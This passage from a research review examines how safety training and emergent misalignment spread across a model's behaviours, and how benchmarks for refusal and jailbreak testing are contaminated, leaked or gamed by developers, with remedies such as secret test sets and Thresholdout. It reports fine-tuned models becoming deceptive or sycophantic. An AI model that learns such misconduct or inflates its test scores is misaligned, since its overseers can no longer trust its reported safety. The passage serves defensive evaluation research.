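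The best evidence for shared traits is in the second row. In Anthropic's experiment, rewriting the advice while keeping the same prompts cut misconduct from 19% to 1% on dilemmas of a different kind. In OpenAI's experiment, the choice of reward made a similar difference with the same conversations. Domingues and colleagues found a similar effect with harmful training. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and, for 12 of the datasets, on the same prompts with good answers. The good answers caused almost no rise in misconduct.

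Any distance calculated only from prompts is the same within each of these pairs, so it can't predict how much a behaviour will spread, though it could still predict where. A supporter of the local reading can say that the responses determine what the model learns and the prompts determine where it applies. To refute that, researchers would need to find large effects on prompts they had measured as far from the training prompts, which neither company tried to do.

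The evidence also counts against the idea that these datasets all strengthen a single trait of being good or evil. Li and colleagues extracted the direction in hidden space that best separated misaligned answers from ordinary ones in each fine-tuned model. In Olmo, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction raised that rate to 15.3%, which is hard to explain if both datasets had strengthened the same trait.

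Domingues and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring behaviour. They tested for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each rise in misconduct as a share of the largest rise possible. Many fine-tuned models had identical scores on the eight questions that most studies use. On the kind of misconduct where two such models differed most, the difference was typically 0.28, four times what random variation in the test items would produce. If misconduct spreads from one subject to another through traits, there seem to be several such traits, and different datasets affect different ones.

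The spread also depends on the model. Across the same 13 datasets, the average rise was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's rise may partly reflect lost ability, because it also did worse on capability tests. The researchers suggest that Qwen's was so small because their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Earlier training may also limit the spread. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, the score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.36 in one and by 0.08 in the other, which had already been through the beneficial-trait training. That model had also had far more reinforcement learning overall, so the trait training may not explain the smaller fall.

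The two readings are partly compatible, because Li and colleagues ranked prompts within each fine-tuned model, while the two companies measured average changes across whole evaluations. Training could change a model's behaviour on almost all prompts and still change it most on those near the training data, which would produce both sets of results. That seems the most likely explanation, but no published experiment tests it directly. Domingues and colleagues make the same complaint about theories of emergent misalignment, because researchers have supported each theory with different models and data.

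The choice of distance measure could also make the local reading true by definition. A model's hidden states might represent that a situation calls for honesty, whether the subject is medicine or programming. A measure that emphasised this feature would place the health conversations close to the programming tests, and improvement on both would count as local. With enough layers and formulas to choose from, a researcher could probably make any result look local by picking a suitable measure. The two readings make different predictions only if researchers choose the measure before they see the results.

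A fair comparison could pair each of Anthropic's two kinds of prompt, dilemmas like those in the test and requests for advice, with two kinds of response, those that only show good conduct and those that also give carefully rewritten reasons for it. All four training sets would contain the same number of tokens, and the researchers would use the same procedure to produce the reasoned responses for both kinds of prompt. They would fix the distance measure in advance and train several models on each set. If trained behaviour spreads mainly to similar situations, the dilemmas should work better than the requests for advice, whichever kind of response is used. If the spread depends mainly on shared reasons, the reasoned responses should work better than the plain ones for both kinds of prompt, including on the test cases farthest from the training data.

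## Keeping the test informative when developers respond to it

A held-out set measures generalisation only while the developer neither trains on it nor uses it to make decisions. This rarely lasts long, because a developer who learns that a model fails a test will usually try to fix the failures.

### How a held-out set stops being held out

Published test prompts can enter a later model's training data without anyone intending it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checks pretrained models for this by showing each one a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. A model that then writes other test questions word for word, with their answers, has almost certainly trained on them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When the researchers marked every reproduced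 item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of four models to last.

A tester can run the same check with a published list of harmful prompts. If the model reproduces the next prompts on the list, the list has leaked into its training data. If it doesn't, the prompts may still have been in that data, perhaps reworded.

Rewordings are the harder problem, and they are common when a developer has a language model write training examples based on test prompts. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for items that posed the same problem as a test item in different words. They found the training items with the embeddings most similar to each test item's, had a language model judge whether each pair posed the same problem, and checked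 a sample of its judgments by hand. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the rewordings they found. In a refusal test, the language model would judge whether two prompts make the same harmful request in different disguises. Only someone with access to the training data can run this search, so a developer should also record which prompts each synthetic example came from.

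A developer may also train directly on the test prompts that the model failed. Evaluators can then write new prompts by the same process to check whether the improvement generalises. If refusal rises from 70% to 95% on the original prompts but only from 70% to 78% on the new ones, most of the gain is specific to the prompts the developer trained on. This comparison needs the refusal rates from before the training because new prompts can be harder than the old ones.

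Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, took unusual care over this comparison. They wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and required the two sets to pass four tests:

- Models whose training data predated TruthfulQA scored about the same on both.
- The similarities between question embeddings followed the same pattern.
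- A classifier trained to tell the sets apart did little better than chance.
- People couldn't pick out the new questions.

The researchers then evaluated 20 models, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the sets are equivalent, since the margin of error on difficulty reached eight points for one of the models with older training data. The researchers also had to leave out the questions that TruthfulQA's creators selected because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection. A refusal test built from one model's failures will have the same problem unless the tester keeps a copy of the model.

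Without this matching, a drop on new prompts is hard to interpret. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the classifier Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. But the new prompts relied more on context and less on explicitly harmful wording, so they may have been harder.

New prompts from the same process can also fail to reveal a problem. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, but not on a related benchmark. Olmo scored near chance on that benchmark, so a small gain would have been hard to see. If refusal behaves similarly, training on test prompts could raise refusal on new prompts of the same style but hardly at all on other prompts. The tester therefore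 also needs prompts from a different source.

Finally, a developer can make a test less informative without training on it, by using its scores to choose among models. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true refusal rate of 80%, and the developer scores each on 500 prompts. If chance affects each score independently, the highest score will be about 83%. To avoid this inflated estimate, the developer can score the chosen version once on a second set that wasn't used to choose it, as Chen and colleagues did with their audits.

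### The evaluation game

In the contest between evaluator and trainer that Wang and colleagues model, prompts are points in a space. Each training example $s$ covers every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, so a training set $D$ covers the region

$$V_\varepsilon(D)=\bigcup_{s\in D}B(s,\varepsilon)$$

where $B(s,\varepsilon)$ is the neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ around $s$. In round $n$, the evaluator sends a set of queries $E_n$. The miss ratio is the share of them outside the region covered so far:

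$$r_n=\frac{|E_n\setminus V_\varepsilon(D_n)|}{|E_n|}$$

The trainer then adds the queries to the training set, along with transformed copies such as paraphrases.

In the simplest example, the space is a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator starts at 0 and moves 1/5 of the way round each time, so it can make only five different queries. The trainer can copy points by rotating them 1/3 or 2/3 of the way round. All these positions are multiples of 1/15, so a rotated copy either lands exactly on one of the evaluator's points or is at least 1/15 away from all of them.

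If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/15, the copies are useless. The trainer has to learn each point separately, and the evaluator gets five uncovered queries. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.08, slightly above 1/15, the game can go like this:

| Round | Query | Already covered? | Points the trainer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | No | 1/5, plus 2/3 and 13/15 (0 and 1/5 rotated by 2/3) |
| 3 | 2/5 | No | 2/5 |
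| 4 | 3/5 | Yes, by 2/3 | None needed |
| 5 | 4/5 | Yes, by 13/15 | None needed |

The evaluator now gets three uncovered queries. The trainer could reduce this further to two by adding 1/3, a rotated copy of 0, in the first round. That point covers 2/5.

The example shows that a small increase in how far training generalises can sharply reduce the number of failures left to find. The result also depends on the trainer's transformations. If the trainer could rotate by fifths, its copies would land exactly on the evaluator's points, and the evaluator would get one uncovered query however small $\varepsilon$ was. Similarly, a developer who knows how a tester rewrites prompts can train on prompts close to the tester's, which is a reason to keep the rewriting method secret.

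A circle is a poor model of real prompts, however. The evaluator in the model sends five queries in a fixed order, while real testers can write any number of prompts and change their approach. Coverage in the model is all or nothing, with the same radius everywhere, but in the paper's fine-tuning experiment refusal declined gradually and often remained well above zero far from the training prompts. The model also does not penalise over-refusal, so a trainer could win by making the AI refuse everything.

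Real transformations don't behave quite like rotations either. Applying the ROT13 cipher twice restores the original text. Wang and colleagues fitted a mathematical operation to the cipher's effect on embeddings. Applying that operation twice typically scored about 0.52 on a measure where 1 would mean a perfect return to the start. The game is a useful way to think about testing, but a real tester can't use its thresholds to work out how many prompts they need.

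### What the theory of test reuse guarantees

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied how to keep a test set accurate when analysts use its scores to decide what to try next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), they used random data to show how reusing a test set this way can inflate its scores. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They then built a classifier from 500 features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and it scored over 63% on the held-out examples. A developer who tries hundreds of changes to the safety data and keeps those that raise the held-out score is making the same mistake.

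Thresholdout is an algorithm that sits between the analyst and the held-out set. For each question, such as a model's accuracy, it compares the averages on the training and held-out sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they don't, it returns the held-out average with some random noise and deducts one from a budget $B$. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

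Until then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, all of up to $m$ answers are within $\tau$ of the true value, provided that the number of held-out examples $n$ is at least

$$C\,\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\sqrt{B\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

for some constant $C$. The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so analysts can ask a great many as long as few of them use up the budget.

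The explicit version of the bound has such large constants that 100 answers accurate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would require about 55 million prompts. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the values in the proof for direct use, and looser settings prevented overfitting in their simulation.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the analyst learns about them only through the algorithm. Clusters of related prompts are not independent. When a test uses unfamiliar prompts, refusal rates on the training and held-out sets will usually differ, so nearly every question will use up some of the budget. The theorem holds with any other estimate in place of the training average, so the tester could instead compare against a public practice set from the same source as the secret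 prompts.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a simpler method for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds published scores. With a margin of two points, a team whose displayed failure rate is 20% would still see 20% after submitting a model that fails 19.1% of the time. If its next model failed 16.3% of the time, the display would change to 16%. Teams therefore can't learn from small, random changes in their scores.

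The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score is within about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true score of the best model submitted so far, for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples. It doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt also assume that examples are independent and, in the version with one ladder per team, that each team has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

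Both methods limit what a developer can learn from scores, but neither helps if the developer obtains the prompts. They also don't show how a model behaves on kinds of prompt missing from the held-out set. A tester with a few hundred prompts can still apply the main lesson by releasing few scores, rounding them, and ignoring small improvements.

### Secret, rotating and fresh prompts

Testers can protect prompts in three main ways:

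| Test set | Cost | Comparability over time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and fixed | Writing the prompts once, then keeping them secure | High, since every model gets the same prompts | Grows with each model tested and each score released |
| Rotating | Writing and checking a new set at regular intervals | Moderate, if the tester runs some of the same models on the old and new sets | Limited mainly to the period in which each set is in use |
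| Fresh for each test | Low for automatic generation, but someone must check every new set | Low, unless the tester measures how difficulty changes | Low for individual prompts, but developers can learn the generator's style |

A fixed set of test prompts can leak through testing, because a tester who sends the prompts to a model on its developer's servers gives the developer a copy, whatever the developer has promised to do with it.

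*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), for example, uses a small group of models to automatically turn a list of harmful goals into new attack prompts. To compare results over time, a tester can keep an unchanged open-weight model as a reference. If that model refuses 80% of the old prompts and 74% of the new ones, the new set is about six points harder for it. The difference might be larger or smaller for another model, so several reference models are better than one.

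In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a benchmark that combines public and secret material. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used published jailbreak techniques to disguise 264 harmful requests from a public practice set. They keep their choice of techniques and the finished prompts secret from everyone except authorised reviewers. They tested only open-weight models, partly to control who retains the prompts.

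Developers could have trained on the plain requests and the published techniques even without knowing how the benchmark combines them. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how a model handles new requests than it would be if the requests had also been secret. MLCommons plans to draw future requests from its private set.

Maple and colleagues also kept about 15 separate requests for choosing the settings of each attack. They disclose one lapse, in which a version of Qwen 2.5 7B helped to generate one of the 11 attacks and was also among the eight models tested. Removing that attack could lower the model's measured rate of unsafe responses under attack, $R$, by at most $(1-R)/10$, or seven percentage points if $R$ is 30%.

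The benchmark also shows how changing a test makes its results harder to compare over time. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.6 points on average, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier version. MLCommons warns against reading the smaller increase as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

### What to disclose when the prompts stay secret

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) identifies five ways a model can score well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Keeping the test set private prevents only one of them, training on the test items themselves. The model may still have trained on the source material for the items, on later reports of events it is supposed to predict, or on many items with the same pattern. A model with tools may also find the answers during the test. In a refusal test,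 for example, it might search the web and find its prompt on a list of harmful requests.

One paper proposes a disclosure form that gives the status of each of five problems as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. "Unknown" should come with a reason: nobody outside the company could find out, the tester didn't check, or the answer is confidential. When the paper applied this form to 38 published documents, none addressed all five problems, and only 13% fully described the test setup and the number of attempts allowed. The percentages are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

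For a secret refusal test, a report should state:

- who wrote the prompts, when and by what procedure, with the numbers of harmful prompts, harmless prompts and clusters
- the rule for the correct response, including borderline cases
- how similar the prompts are to the safety training data, or why this is unknown
- who has had access to the prompts, including any company that hosted a tested model
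- how many model versions the developer compared, and how many test scores it saw before choosing one
- the model version, system instructions, tools, sampling settings and number of attempts
- refusal rates before and after training for each source and distance band, with confidence intervals
- the judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample of responses from this test

The MLCommons benchmark shows why the sample should come from the test itself. On a separate set of labelled responses, its judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. At that rate, the judge would have labelled 37.9% of the benchmark's responses unsafe even if all of them had been safe. It labelled only 18.7% of the responses to jailbreaks unsafe, so it must have flagged safe responses less often on the benchmark, but readers can't tell how much less often.

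The tester can publish a few retired prompts to show the test's style and difficulty. Before testing begins, the tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full set of prompts, a short code that would change if anyone altered a prompt. An auditor with access to the prompts could later check them against the hash, search for near-copies in the training data, and rescore a sample of the responses.
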